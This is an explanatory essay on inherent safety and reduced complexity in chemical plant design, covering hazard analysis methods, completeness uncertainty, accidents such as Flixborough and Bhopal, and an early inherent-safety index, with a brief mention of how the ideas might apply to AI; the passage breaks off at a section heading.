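# Inherent Safety and Reduced Complexity: Designing Systems That Analysts Can Model

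## What it takes to analyze a dangerous system

Inherent safety means making a dangerous system safer by removing the danger instead of adding alarms, barriers and rules to control it. A related idea is to keep a system simple enough that people can predict what it will do. Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, proposed inherent safety in 1978. *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design* (Murphy and Ackroyd, 2024) quotes his description of it as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied much of the argument for simplicity with his account of interactive complexity and tight coupling, two properties that let small faults combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone can step in. Engineers have applied both ideas to chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and researchers now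 ask how far they apply to artificial intelligence.

Inherent safety and reduced complexity both respond to a weakness in safety analysis. Analysts have to work out how a dangerous system can go wrong before it does. Their methods are good, but they cover only the accidents that somebody thought to include.

### Hazards, risks and how analysts look for them

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of that harm combined with its severity. A cylinder of chlorine gas is a hazard because chlorine is toxic to breathe. The hazard is the same in a locked steel room as on a school playground, but the risk is very different. Hendershot (2004) concludes in *Inherently Safer Design* that designers can eliminate a hazard only by changing the material or the conditions of its use. Locks, alarms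 and training affect only the risk.

*Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), a US Department of Energy handbook, describes a small plant on a concrete roof. The plant feeds chlorine from a cylinder into the water of a cooling tower to stop algae and bacteria from growing.

One way to analyze a dangerous system is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one pipe or vessel at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "none", "more" and "reverse". For each word, the team works out what could cause that departure from normal and what would follow. In DOE's *Example HAZOP Study for the Cooling Water Chlorination System* (2004), "none" becomes "no flow". A failed pump causes it, and no chlorine reaches the tower.

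A fault tree starts from one bad outcome and works backward. Suppose the outcome is that someone near the tower breathes toxic gas. This happens only if gas escapes and the warning fails, so the analyst joins those two events with an AND gate. Each event has several possible causes, which the analyst joins with OR gates. Gas escapes if a valve leaks, a pipe breaks, or a fire melts the cylinder's fusible plug (a plug that gives way in heat so that the cylinder does not burst). The warning fails if the gas detector is dead or nobody heeds the alarm. The three causes of escape and two causes of a failed warning make six combinations that lead to harm. Analysts call these combinations minimal cut sets.

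An event tree runs forward instead. The analyst picks one initiating event, say the broken pipe, and branches on whether each expected response happens, such as the detector working or someone closing the valve. Every path ends in recovery or in harm.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines fault trees and event trees and assigns frequencies and probabilities to the events in them. In a made-up example, if each of three kinds of escape happens once in a hundred years and the warning fails one time in ten, analysts would expect three harmful releases in a thousand years.

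### The sequences nobody listed

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2014) formally defines risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. The subscript c after the closing bracket stands for "complete". An analyst can estimate every likelihood in the set cautiously and still get the total risk badly wrong if a scenario is missing.

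Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether a risk model leaves anything out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides it into known and unknown. The known kind comes from things analysts knowingly leave out, such as earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, because they lack a method or a budget or believe the contribution is negligible, while the unknown kind comes from things nobody has recognized. More data does not remove either kind. A thousand pump records will sharpen the estimate of how often pumps fail, but they will not reveal a branch missing from the model.

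DOE's *Checklist Analysis of Cooling Water Chlorination System* (2004) records an example from the chlorine plant, where the supplier once sent a cylinder of phosgene, an even more poisonous gas, and the maintenance staff have tested deliveries ever since. An analyst asking which parts could break would not have found this, since nothing broke. If we add to the made-up figures that once in fifty years someone connects such a cylinder, gas escapes, and the detector, built for chlorine, does not register it, that makes twenty harmful releases in a thousand years, compared with three from everything on the tree.

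Careful analyses of real plants also miss hazards. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a fertilizer plant where a HAZOP team, led by facilitators with decades of experience, generated 436 actions before startup. None addressed the need for a seal gas valve to shut when the methanator unit tripped, and that gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls identifying hazards and scenarios the weakest link in risk assessment.

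A correct list can also go out of date. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst in the reactor, and early tests supported this. The composition of the catalyst then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. In 2014 the two reacted during a restart. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended. This trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protective devices did not fail. A fault tree that includes only component failures would therefore miss this kind of accident.

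Even a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can miss much of a system's risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) estimates that just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, on which Challenger was destroyed, the risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. The higher figure is itself an estimate, from a model that NASA built after the Shuttle's second fatal accident. Some of the gap arose because engineers knew that the O-rings, the seals that failed on Challenger, could fail in the cold but underrated the danger. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over those first 25 flights, and that it fell significantly only after accidents had exposed its main causes.

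For nuclear reactors, Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA, had predicted one per 20,000 for American plants. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,080 reactor-years is about 4 percent, so luck does not easily explain the difference. The comparison is rough, because one of the three accidents was at Chernobyl, a plant with a Soviet design that the American study did not cover.

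The third accident, at Fukushima, is an example of known incompleteness. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had estimated that core damage would occur about once in a million reactor-years. Its PRAs left out external events such as tsunamis. They also treated each reactor unit separately and assumed that a unit without power could draw on its neighbor. In March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 could not get that help. The analysts knew that the PRAs excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, but the estimate still did not include the risk from them.

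### Analyze harder, or leave less to analyze

One response is to search better. Leveson's method, STPA, treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a chain of broken parts. Analysts map who or what controls each process and what information each controller has, then look for commands that would be unsafe even when every part is working. A team that applied STPA to the fertilizer plant, without knowing about the fire, found the cause that the HAZOP team had missed, with less than half the people and in less than half the time. This is decent evidence that a better search finds more, though it can't show that the search found everything. It also covers only one plant, and the account comes from the method's inventor.

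Analysts can also estimate the probability of failure from causes they have not identified. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) adds a branch for "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree and sets its probability using what engineers believe about similar systems. Let K be the probability of failure from listed causes and T the probability from all causes. If listed and unknown causes are independent, the unknown branch has probability (T − K) / (1 − K). When the analysis gives 10 percent and experience with similar systems suggests 30, the unknown branch comes to 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22 percent. This gives a more realistic total and a hint about which subsystems deserve a closer look, but it does not show engineers what to guard against.

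The other response is to change the system so that there is less to find. Part of the benefit is that the analyst has fewer combinations of failures to check. A plant with twenty parts has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of parts that could fail together, and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. Removing five parts, a quarter of the total, leaves 105 pairs and 455 triples, a reduction of 45 percent and 60 percent. The counts are higher for real parts, which can fail in more than one way. A valve, for example, can stick open or shut. If every part can fail in two ways, the twenty-part plant has 760 pairs of failures and 9,120 triples.

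The number of combinations measures the size of the search but is a poor guide to risk, because most combinations are harmless. Risk also depends heavily on which five parts are removed. Removing the gas detector and the backup equipment makes the plant easier to analyze but more dangerous.

Deleting the hazard has a much larger effect on the tree. Hendershot mentions swimming pools that disinfect their water with a solid chlorinating agent in place of cylinders of chlorine gas. Suppose the cooling tower does the same. The fault tree for the roof, with an unknown branch added, has this form:

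harm = H and (C₁ or C₂ or C₃ or U) and W

H stands for the presence of a cylinder of toxic gas, the Cs for the three listed ways the gas can escape, U for every way nobody listed, and W for the failure of the warning. If H is false, the whole expression is false, whatever U contains. Removing the cylinders also rules out the mistaken phosgene delivery, because a plant that orders no gas cylinders will not receive the wrong one. A better detector makes only W less likely, and it helps against an unlisted cause only if it can detect that cause.

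Working on the hazard first has two limitations. First, designers must know that the hazard exists. ISO/IEC define "safe" as protected from recognized hazards, not from all hazards. Still, noticing that chlorine is poisonous is far easier than foreseeing every way it might escape, which is the main reason to start with the hazard. Second, the replacement has hazards of its own that must be analyzed. Solid chlorinating agents are strong oxidizers, and some give off chlorine if they get damp or touch an acid. Hendershot therefore insists that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. In his example, carbon dioxide replaces a flammable, toxic solvent but does the same job only at high pressure.

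### The order of preference

Hendershot ranks four kinds of safety measures, "usually (but not always)" from most to least reliable: inherent, passive, active, procedural. On the roof, the inherent measure is the solid agent. A sealed enclosure strong enough to hold whatever leaks would be passive, because it needs no power, signal or operator. A detector that closes a valve is active, because a sensor has to detect the gas and a mechanism has to move. The plant responded to the phosgene cylinder by testing each delivery, a procedural measure that works only as long as somebody does the test.

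Added protection is also one more thing to analyze. Early car air bags, an active measure, sometimes killed or seriously injured small passengers in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly.

ISO/IEC prescribe much the same order in three steps: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They base this order on experience. Measures built into a product are likely to go on working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. They do not allow manufacturers to substitute instructions for the first two steps. ISO/IEC define inherently safe design more loosely than Hendershot does, counting any design change that reduces risk. A thicker pressure vessel would arguably qualify, though Hendershot would call it passive.

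Few plants can eliminate every hazard, so engineers also rely on defense in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure or mistaken assumption leads to harm. If three independent layers each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a common cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, disables all three one time in a thousand, they fail together about one time in a thousand. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a toxic gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, had many layers. Leveson attributes their failure to poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressures that led the plant to turn off some protections, including refrigeration.

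*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the ISO/IEC guide priority over more general risk standards as a basis for managing the most capable AI systems. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and write software. An AI agent is such a model using tools over many steps, for instance to run code, send messages or change files. Ziosi and colleagues consider the frameworks for anticipating misuse of these systems immature, particularly because what a system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it.

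## Removing or reducing the hazard

### Flixborough and the lecture that followed

In 1974 the chemical company Nypro was making ingredients for nylon at Flixborough, England, by reacting air with hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (Edwards, 2014) describes six large reactors in a row, each slightly lower than the last so that the liquid flowed downhill through them at 155 °C and ten times atmospheric pressure. Only 6 percent of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass. For every ton that reacted, nearly sixteen tons had to be recirculated, so the plant always held a large amount.

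When the fifth reactor leaked, the staff removed it and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody tested the pipe properly or studied the hazards of the change. The pipe's bellows failed, and 40 tons of hot vapor escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Many more would have died if it had not been a Saturday.

Trevor Kletz concluded that the leak was large because the plant contained so much to leak, a less obvious lesson than the one about the pipe. In Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), he recalled that neither the official inquiry nor most commentators had thought of this. Murphy and Ackroyd still call the pipe the principal cause, but they add that the result was worse because the control room was too close and the cyclohexane was above its normal boiling point (about 81 °C), so that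 only pressure kept it liquid.

Kletz gave his lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", to the Society of Chemical Industry in December 1977, and a journal published it the following May. Until then, according to Edwards, the usual way to make a plant safer was to improve its procedures, automatic cut-offs and emergency response. Kletz asked whether the plant needed so much hazardous material, whether a less hazardous one would do, and whether the process had to run so hot or at such high pressure. He first called the approach "intrinsically safer". Dennis Hendershot explains in CEP (2012), a chemical engineering magazine, that "intrinsically" later became "inherently" because "intrinsically safe" already described some electrical equipment.

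The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, divides inherent safety into four strategies: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. Simplifying means leaving out needless complexity, which mainly reduces the number of ways a plant can go wrong. The other three remove or reduce the hazard itself.

### Elimination

Minimizing or substituting a dangerous material eliminates the hazard when the quantity of the material, or its dangerous property, falls to zero. Every accident sequence that depends on that material or property then disappears. Some drugs and pesticides take several reactions to make, and plants often separate out the product of one reaction before starting the next. Murphy and Ackroyd point out that a plant that can skip this separation has no intermediate product to store or move. There is then no storage tank to overfill and no transfer line to burst,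 though the reaction vessel still has its own hazards.

Designers often cannot eliminate a hazard because it is the reason for making the product. Hendershot's example is gasoline, which would be useless if it did not burn.

### Minimization

Minimization reduces the mass of hazardous material, or the amount of energy, in one place. This eliminates the accident sequences that end in a large release. The same faults cause a small release instead, which can still kill someone standing beside the leak. Leaks do not necessarily become rarer, since a small tank has valves and joints too.

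The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires many companies to estimate how far a worst-case release of toxic gas would travel. Under EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009), the analyst assumes that everything in the largest vessel escapes within ten minutes, in a light wind and stable air. A table gives the distance at which the gas thins to its "toxic endpoint", the concentration that EPA treats as the threshold of serious harm.

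In a release from a tank holding 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of chlorine, the gas escapes at 1,000 pounds a minute and stays above the endpoint for 6.6 miles in open country or 3.0 miles in a built-up area. With 1,000 pounds in the tank, the rate is 100 pounds a minute and the distances are 2.2 and 0.9 miles. Cutting the quantity tenfold therefore cuts the distance to about a third. The area within reach matters more, because the wind could blow in any direction. In open country, that area shrinks from about 137 square miles to about 15, nearly in proportion to the quantity.

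Suppose instead that the company keeps the full 10,000 pounds and puts a building around the tank. For an ordinary closed building, EPA's method multiplies the release rate by 0.55. This reduces the distance in open country to about 5 miles, but only if the doors are shut and the walls survive the release.

EPA warns that these distances are not accurate predictions and that any beyond six to ten miles are very uncertain. In one EPA example for a different gas, the agency's table gives 3.6 miles, while two computer models give 2.2 and 2.7. The ratio between two distances from the same table is probably more reliable than either distance.

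A company could also exploit a gap in the method, which counts only the largest vessel. Replacing one 10,000-pound tank with ten 1,000-pound tanks cuts the official worst case by as much as removing nine-tenths of the chlorine. The benefit may be real if the tanks are far enough apart, but a fire or an earthquake could break all ten at once, and ten sets of valves could leak instead of one.

### Substitution

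Substitution replaces a material with a less hazardous one, such as one that is less toxic or less likely to catch fire. One of Edwards's examples is acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics. It can be made from acetylene and hydrogen cyanide, both of which can explode, but making it from propylene, ammonia and oxygen is less hazardous. This change eliminates the accident sequences that begin with a leak of hydrogen cyanide from the feed pipes. Propylene can still catch fire, and acrylonitrile, which is on EPA's list of toxic liquids, can still leak.

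A substitution can be as small as changing the fluid in a seal. In 1995 an explosion and fire at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers who had been blending a mixture known to be unstable in contact with water. The blender used water for cooling and in its mechanical seal. Murphy and Ackroyd suggest that an inert oil in the seal would have been inherently safer. Water could still have reached the mixture from the cooling system, so they also suggest indirect cooling.

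### Moderation

Moderation keeps the same material but holds it in a less dangerous state, by lowering its temperature, pressure or concentration. Diluting ammonia with water is one example. A liquid boils when its vapor pressure, the pressure of the gas it gives off, reaches the pressure of the surrounding air. At 21 °C pure ammonia has a vapor pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so it stays liquid only in a pressure vessel. If the vessel splits, the ammonia boils violently and forms a cloud. Edwards notes that in a solution of 19 percent ammonia in water, the ammonia's share of the vapor pressure is far below one atmosphere. For a 20 percent solution, the nearest strength it lists, EPA (1999) gives an average of 190 millimeters of mercury, or a quarter of an atmosphere, over the first ten minutes after a spill. The spilled solution forms a pool and gives off ammonia from its surface without boiling.

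EPA's formulas show how much this helps. Suppose a site needs 10,000 pounds of ammonia. Pure and under pressure, all of it escapes in ten minutes, at 1,000 pounds a minute. As a 20 percent solution, it comes with 40,000 pounds of water, and if the tank spills, the ammonia evaporates at

50,000 × 0.53 × 1.4 × 0.015 ≈ 557 pounds a minute

Here 0.53 converts pounds of solution into square feet of a pool one centimeter deep, 1.4 allows for the wind, and 0.015 is the evaporation factor for this strength. The rate is still more than half the rate for pure ammonia, because the spill spreads over 26,500 square feet. If a low wall, or dike, confines the spill to 2,000 square feet, the rate falls to 2,000 × 1.4 × 0.015 = 42 pounds a minute.

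| 10,000 pounds of ammonia | Release rate (pounds a minute) | Distance, open country (miles) | Distance, built-up area (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, under pressure | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% solution, no dike | 557 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20% solution, 2,000-square-foot dike | 42 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In open country, dilution alone shortens the distance by less than a third. Adding the dike shortens it more, but this passive measure works here only because the diluted ammonia stays on the ground. A dike does little for a pressurized tank whose contents escape as gas.

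The diluted solution still contains all the ammonia. If the solution is hot and its vapor pressure is unknown, EPA's cautious rule is to assume that all the ammonia escapes as gas in ten minutes, the same 1,000 pounds a minute as before. Dilution therefore addresses accidents in which a cool tank breaks, but not those in which the solution is already hot.

Refrigeration is another way to moderate a hazard. In one of EPA's examples, 50,000 pounds of refrigerated chlorine spills into a small dike and evaporates at 73 pounds a minute. If the same chlorine were stored under pressure at ordinary temperature, EPA would treat the spill as a release of 5,000 pounds a minute. But the chlorine stays cold only while the refrigeration runs, so this kind of moderation depends on an active system.

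### Bhopal

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a very toxic liquid that Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary used to make pesticides at Bhopal. It was an intermediate, produced in one step and used up in the next. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience*, MIC boils at 39 °C, gives off heat when it reacts with water, and forms a vapor that stays near the ground. Plants that store it keep it between −10 and 0 °C. On the night of 2 December 1984, the Bhopal plant was not making MIC but had a large quantity stored.

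Water got into a tank, possibly, Edwards writes, through a leaky valve while workers were cleaning the pipes. The plant had four safeguards against what followed:

- Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved it to another area.
- A scrubber should have neutralized at least some of the gas with caustic solution, but it was not active. The solution was warm the next morning, so it may have caught a little.
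- A flare should have burned the rest, but it was out of service because of a corroded pipe.
- A curtain of water sprays was also corroded, and its designers had not planned for a release of this size.

More than 40 tons of MIC escaped into the poor neighborhoods around the plant. Many people ran out of their homes and into the cloud. The National Academy of Sciences cites reports of close to 3,800 immediate deaths. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2009) gives estimates of 2,000 to 4,000 and says the true number may never be known.

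Better maintenance would probably have saved many lives at Bhopal, but Kletz argued that the plant did not need the tank. He wrote in Chemical Processing that storing methyl isocyanate (MIC) was "convenient but nonessential". If the plant had used MIC as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, about ten thousand times less than what escaped. Nobody would have needed to foresee water entering the tank, because there would have been no tank. Kletz also blamed the number of deaths on the shanty town that had grown up near the plant. The National Academy of Sciences counts building far from people as a form of moderation.

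Other companies showed that a plant could run this way. Edwards describes an American plant that had been bringing in MIC by rail tank car from 1,200 miles away. Within six months of the disaster, it was making its own MIC and reacting it immediately, keeping no more than a few pounds on site at any time.

A plant at Institute, West Virginia, similar in design to Bhopal's, kept storing MIC in bulk. In 2008 an explosion in another part of the plant killed two workers, and debris hit the shield around an MIC tank. Murphy and Ackroyd count the shield as a success for inherent safety. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, concluded that debris on a different path could have damaged a vent pipe on the tank and perhaps released the gas. Both are right, but without the tank, avoiding an MIC release would not have depended on the path of the debris.

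During a lawsuit in 2011, an expert accepted by both sides judged the risk from the plant's MIC process to be very low. He based this on his assessment of the site and on only two release scenarios, a small leak from a condenser tube and deliberate sabotage, so the estimate was open to completeness uncertainty. The company gave up MIC production that year, citing delays that would have caused it to miss the growing season.

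### When the hazard moves

The Institute plant had looked at alternatives, and none was best in every respect. The National Academy of Sciences found that the company's process put neighbors at higher risk because it stored MIC, but it also produced much less wastewater, which protected local rivers and streams. Making MIC as a gas and using it immediately would have removed the risk of a catastrophic release, but it would have required a major redesign and given a less pure product.

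Storing less on site can also mean more deliveries by road. If a site uses 120,000 pounds of chlorine a year, a 10,000-pound tank takes 12 deliveries and a 1,000-pound tank takes 120. If a fixed small share of deliveries goes wrong and empties the tank, the small tank has ten times as many such accidents, but each reaches about a tenth of the area, so the average harm from them is about the same. The smaller tank still makes each accident less severe, and accidents unrelated to deliveries, such as a tank rusting through, become smaller without becoming more frequent. The extra trucks also pass through towns where, the National Academy of Sciences points out, emergency services are likely to be less well prepared than those near the plant.

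The American plant in Edwards's account avoided this problem by making the MIC itself, which ended both the shipments and the storage. Some makers of fine chemicals do the same with phosgene. But phosgene is made from chlorine and carbon monoxide, both poisonous, and these sites still need a supply of each.

Substitution can move a hazard too. Many water treatment plants have replaced chlorine gas with bleach, which is much safer for their neighbors. Richard Santo and colleagues warn in CEP (2023) that the factory that makes the bleach may then need more chlorine, so the change may only shift the risk. Delivering bleach may also take more truckloads. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the sites. Moving chlorine from city water plants to one remote factory could protect many people, but it would increase the risk to the factory's neighbors.

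A substitute can also bring a hazard of its own. Santo and colleagues give the example of pumps without seals, which cannot leak through a seal but can heat up quickly if they run dry. Murphy and Ackroyd mention solvents with a low boiling point, which help limit the temperature of a runaway reaction by boiling but give off more flammable vapor.

The harder cases are those where nobody knows the new hazard yet. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither, and chemists took about forty years to work out that these compounds could destroy the ozone layer. Murphy and Ackroyd see a similar risk in new "green" chemicals, some of which turn out to be unstable or unexpectedly reactive. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987) argued in *Bhopal* that the disaster cast doubt on whether anyone can know enough in advance about a complex chemical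 process to design a totally safe one. That doubt also applies to new processes that look safer, and an old material at least has a longer record of accidents to learn from.

### Why "safer" and not "safe"

Hendershot writes in Chemical Engineering Progress that probably no technology will ever be safer with respect to every hazard. This is why engineers call one design "inherently safer" than another, since "inherently safe" would suggest that no hazard was left. He therefore wants designers to consider all the hazards of a process, and to use passive, active and procedural measures for those that remain.

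This answers the criticism that the principle promises too much, but it does not tell an engineer how to weigh a smaller gas cloud against a dirtier river, and the people affected may not agree. The National Academy of Sciences describes a hypothetical company owner who would accept a small risk of a spill that could harm the neighbors to avoid a much larger risk of a fire in the plant, a trade the neighbors might well refuse.

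Kletz's claim was modest from the start. In the printed lecture he said that he did not want to ban large inventories, that alternatives would take time and might often be impossible, and that good design and operation could keep a large inventory under control where a plant really needed one. He complained that designers had usually given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had accepted whatever the design called for. He thought that if they tried to reduce it, they could in many cases.

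## Early design choices and the slow spread of inherently safer plants

Designers usually settle the size of a plant's inventory long before anyone calculates it. When a company chooses a chemical reaction, it also chooses the materials the plant has to hold, and the speed of the reaction largely determines the quantities. An engineer who joins the project a year later can shrink a tank or put a wall around it, but can seldom eliminate the material inside.

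### What each stage leaves open

Lawrence's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes* (1996), breaks the design of a plant into stages. Chemists choose the route, meaning the raw materials and the sequence of reactions that turns them into the product. Engineers then draw a flowsheet of the main vessels and the streams between them, and add valves, pumps and controls in a piping and instrumentation diagram. After that, they set exact sizes, lay out the site and design each piece of equipment. Changing the flowsheet may take an hour or two at a computer, but changing one vessel during detailed design can take weeks or months because other parts already depend on it.

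Substitution happens mostly when designers choose the chemical route. The Bhopal plant made carbaryl, an insecticide, by reacting phosgene with methylamine to get MIC and then reacting the MIC with naphthol. Lawrence describes another route that uses the same three raw materials but reacts the phosgene with the naphthol first and then adds the methylamine, so no MIC forms. The plant would still have needed phosgene, but the 1984 leak would have been impossible. Once a plant exists, changing the route means rebuilding much of it. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* warns that even changing a solvent or heat-transfer fluid is often difficult late in a project.

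Designers have their main chance to minimize the amount of hazardous material in a plant when they draw up the flowsheet. Until the 1950s, manufacturers made nitroglycerine in one-tonne batches while an operator watched the temperature for signs of a runaway reaction, sitting on a one-legged stool so that he would not fall asleep. The reaction was fast, and only poor mixing slowed it, so engineers replaced the batch vessel with a small device that mixed the liquids as they flowed through it. This cut the time the liquids spent inside from 120 minutes to 2, and the amount inside from 1,000 kilograms to 1.

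Engineers can still apply moderation when they choose the equipment. In 1976 a plant at Seveso, Italy, was making trichlorophenol at 158 °C, and a runaway reaction could start at 185 °C. The steam that heated the reactor was normally at 190 °C, but it rose to 300 °C when demand for steam fell, and it probably overheated the surface of the liquid. The reactor released dioxin that made the surrounding area uninhabitable. Lawrence points out that steam below 185 °C could not have started the reaction, whatever the operators did.

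Layout determines how many separate units the plant has and how far they stand from people. It also affects passive safety in ways that are easy to miss. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz describes a company that copied an existing plant exactly, except that the floors were ten feet apart instead of eight. The change stopped the fluid from circulating by convection.

In an operating plant, simplification is often the easiest principle to apply. Santo and colleagues describe in CEP a plant where staff had reinstalled key relief valves backward after testing because the flanges at both ends were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only one way. Late changes more often add equipment, though. Lawrence repeats an example of Kletz's in which a manhole cover might leak flammable vapor. A better seal might have been enough, but someone adds a tall vent to carry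 the vapor over people's heads, then a flame arrestor in the vent, a platform for cleaning the arrestor, and handrails for the platform.

Engineers are therefore freest to change a plant when they know least about it, a paradox that the chemical engineers Markku Hurme and Mostafizur Rahman have discussed. According to Heikkilä (1999), in *Inherent safety in process plant design*, designers at the preliminary stage know the raw materials, products and by-products, a rough capacity, the main phases of the process, and approximate temperatures and pressures. That is too little for a HAZOP, which needs the finished piping diagram, or for a fault tree, which needs failure rates for equipment that nobody has chosen yet. Jameison (2018), in *Inventory estimation for inherently safer design*, calls the lack of early data the major barrier to considering inherent safety when it would do most good.

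The route reveals most of the hazards because it fixes the chemicals and the approximate conditions. Some researchers have tried to express this early knowledge as a number.

### Scoring a plant that exists only on paper

Edwards and Lawrence published their prototype index of inherent safety in 1993, and Lawrence's thesis describes it in full. The index measures danger, so safer routes score lower. Lawrence considered nineteen properties of a route and kept seven that designers would know early and that he thought mattered most.

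| Input | How the index scores it |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 at 10–30 °C, then roughly one point per 100 °C, up to 10 at 900 °C; extreme cold also scores up to 10 |
| Pressure | 1 up to 90 psi (about 6 atmospheres), rising to 10 at 6,000–8,000 psi, and further beyond that |
| Yield | 0 at 100 percent, up to 10 below 10 percent |
| Inventory | 1 up to 250 tonnes, rising to 10 at 80,000–100,000 tonnes |
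| Toxicity | 0 to 8, with one point for each tenfold fall in the concentration considered acceptable for workers to breathe |
| Flammability | 0 if it does not burn, up to 4 if it catches fire easily and boils below 37.7 °C |
| Explosiveness | 1 to 10, with one point for each 10 percentage points in the range of concentrations in air that can explode |

For each reaction step, the user adds the scores for temperature, pressure and yield to get a process score. The user then adds the other four scores for each chemical in the step and keeps only the total for the worst chemical. The step's score is the sum of these two results, and the route's score is the sum of its step scores.

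Lawrence tried the index on six routes to methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass. The conventional route goes through acetone cyanohydrin and has six steps. In the first, methane, ammonia and oxygen react at 1,200 °C and 3.4 atmospheres to form hydrogen cyanide, with a yield of 64 percent. That gives 10 points for temperature, 1 for pressure and 4 for yield, so the step's process score is 15.

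The chemical score depends on inventory, but the reactor has not been sized yet, so Lawrence estimates the inventory from the production rate. A plant making 50,000 tonnes a year and running 8,000 hours makes 6.25 tonnes an hour. Each molecule of product requires one molecule of hydrogen cyanide. The product has a molecular weight of 100 and hydrogen cyanide 27, so the plant needs 6.25 × 27 / 100 = 1.69 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide an hour. He assumes that the reactor holds an hour's supply at any time. Hydrogen cyanide then scores 1 for inventory and 4 each for flammability, explosiveness and toxicity, a total of 13, the highest of any chemical in the step. The step scores 15 + 13 = 28.

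Lawrence's worked example gives a total of 27. The toxicity limit for hydrogen cyanide, 10 parts per million, falls on the boundary between two bands, and Lawrence placed it in one band in the example and in the other in the published totals. The one-point difference is trivial here, but it shows how much a score can depend on where the bands begin.

The final scores are below. A panel of eight experts also ranked the routes twice, once by judging each route as a whole and once by scoring its individual steps. Lawrence then added up the step scores for each route.

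| Route | Steps | Chemical + process = index | Index per step | Experts' rank, whole route | Experts' rank, from steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 25 + 22 = 47 | 15.7 | 1 (safest) | 1 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 24 + 25 = 49 | 16.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 3 | 35 + 17 = 52 | 17.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Propylene | 4 | 39 + 28 = 67 | 16.8 | 6 | 5 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 4 | 49 + 30 = 79 | 19.8 | 4 | 4 |
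| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 58 + 45 = 103 | 17.2 | 5 | 6 |

The index agrees with the first ranking at 0.83 and with the second at 0.94, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. That is impressive for an index built from seven numbers that a chemist could look up in an afternoon. But the panel was not very independent. Five of its eight members, including Kletz, had ties to Loughborough University, where Lawrence was a student. The panel also agreed at its meeting that none of them had much practice in ranking routes this way. Two members had rated the acetone cyanohydrin route as less dangerous because they had worked on such plants. Their experience may have taught them how to run one safely, or they may have got used to the danger.

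A bigger problem is that a route's total depends heavily on its number of steps. Dividing each total by the number of steps moves the conventional route from worst to fourth. When Lawrence divided both the index and the experts' step-by-step scores in this way, the agreement between them dropped to 0.49. Kidam, Hassim and Hurme found the same pattern in *Enhancement of Inherent Safety in Chemical Industry* using R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that another set accounts for. R² between the prototype index and the experts' scores is 0.87 for whole routes but 0.36 for single steps. Heikkilä's later index does better on both, at 0.97 and 0.62, but it too does much worse on steps than on routes.

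Counting steps is reasonable because each step adds pipes and joints that can leak, and more intermediate chemicals. But some of the panel doubted that two steps are twice as bad as one, and the index is of little use to a designer choosing between two ways of carrying out the same step.

### What the scores leave out

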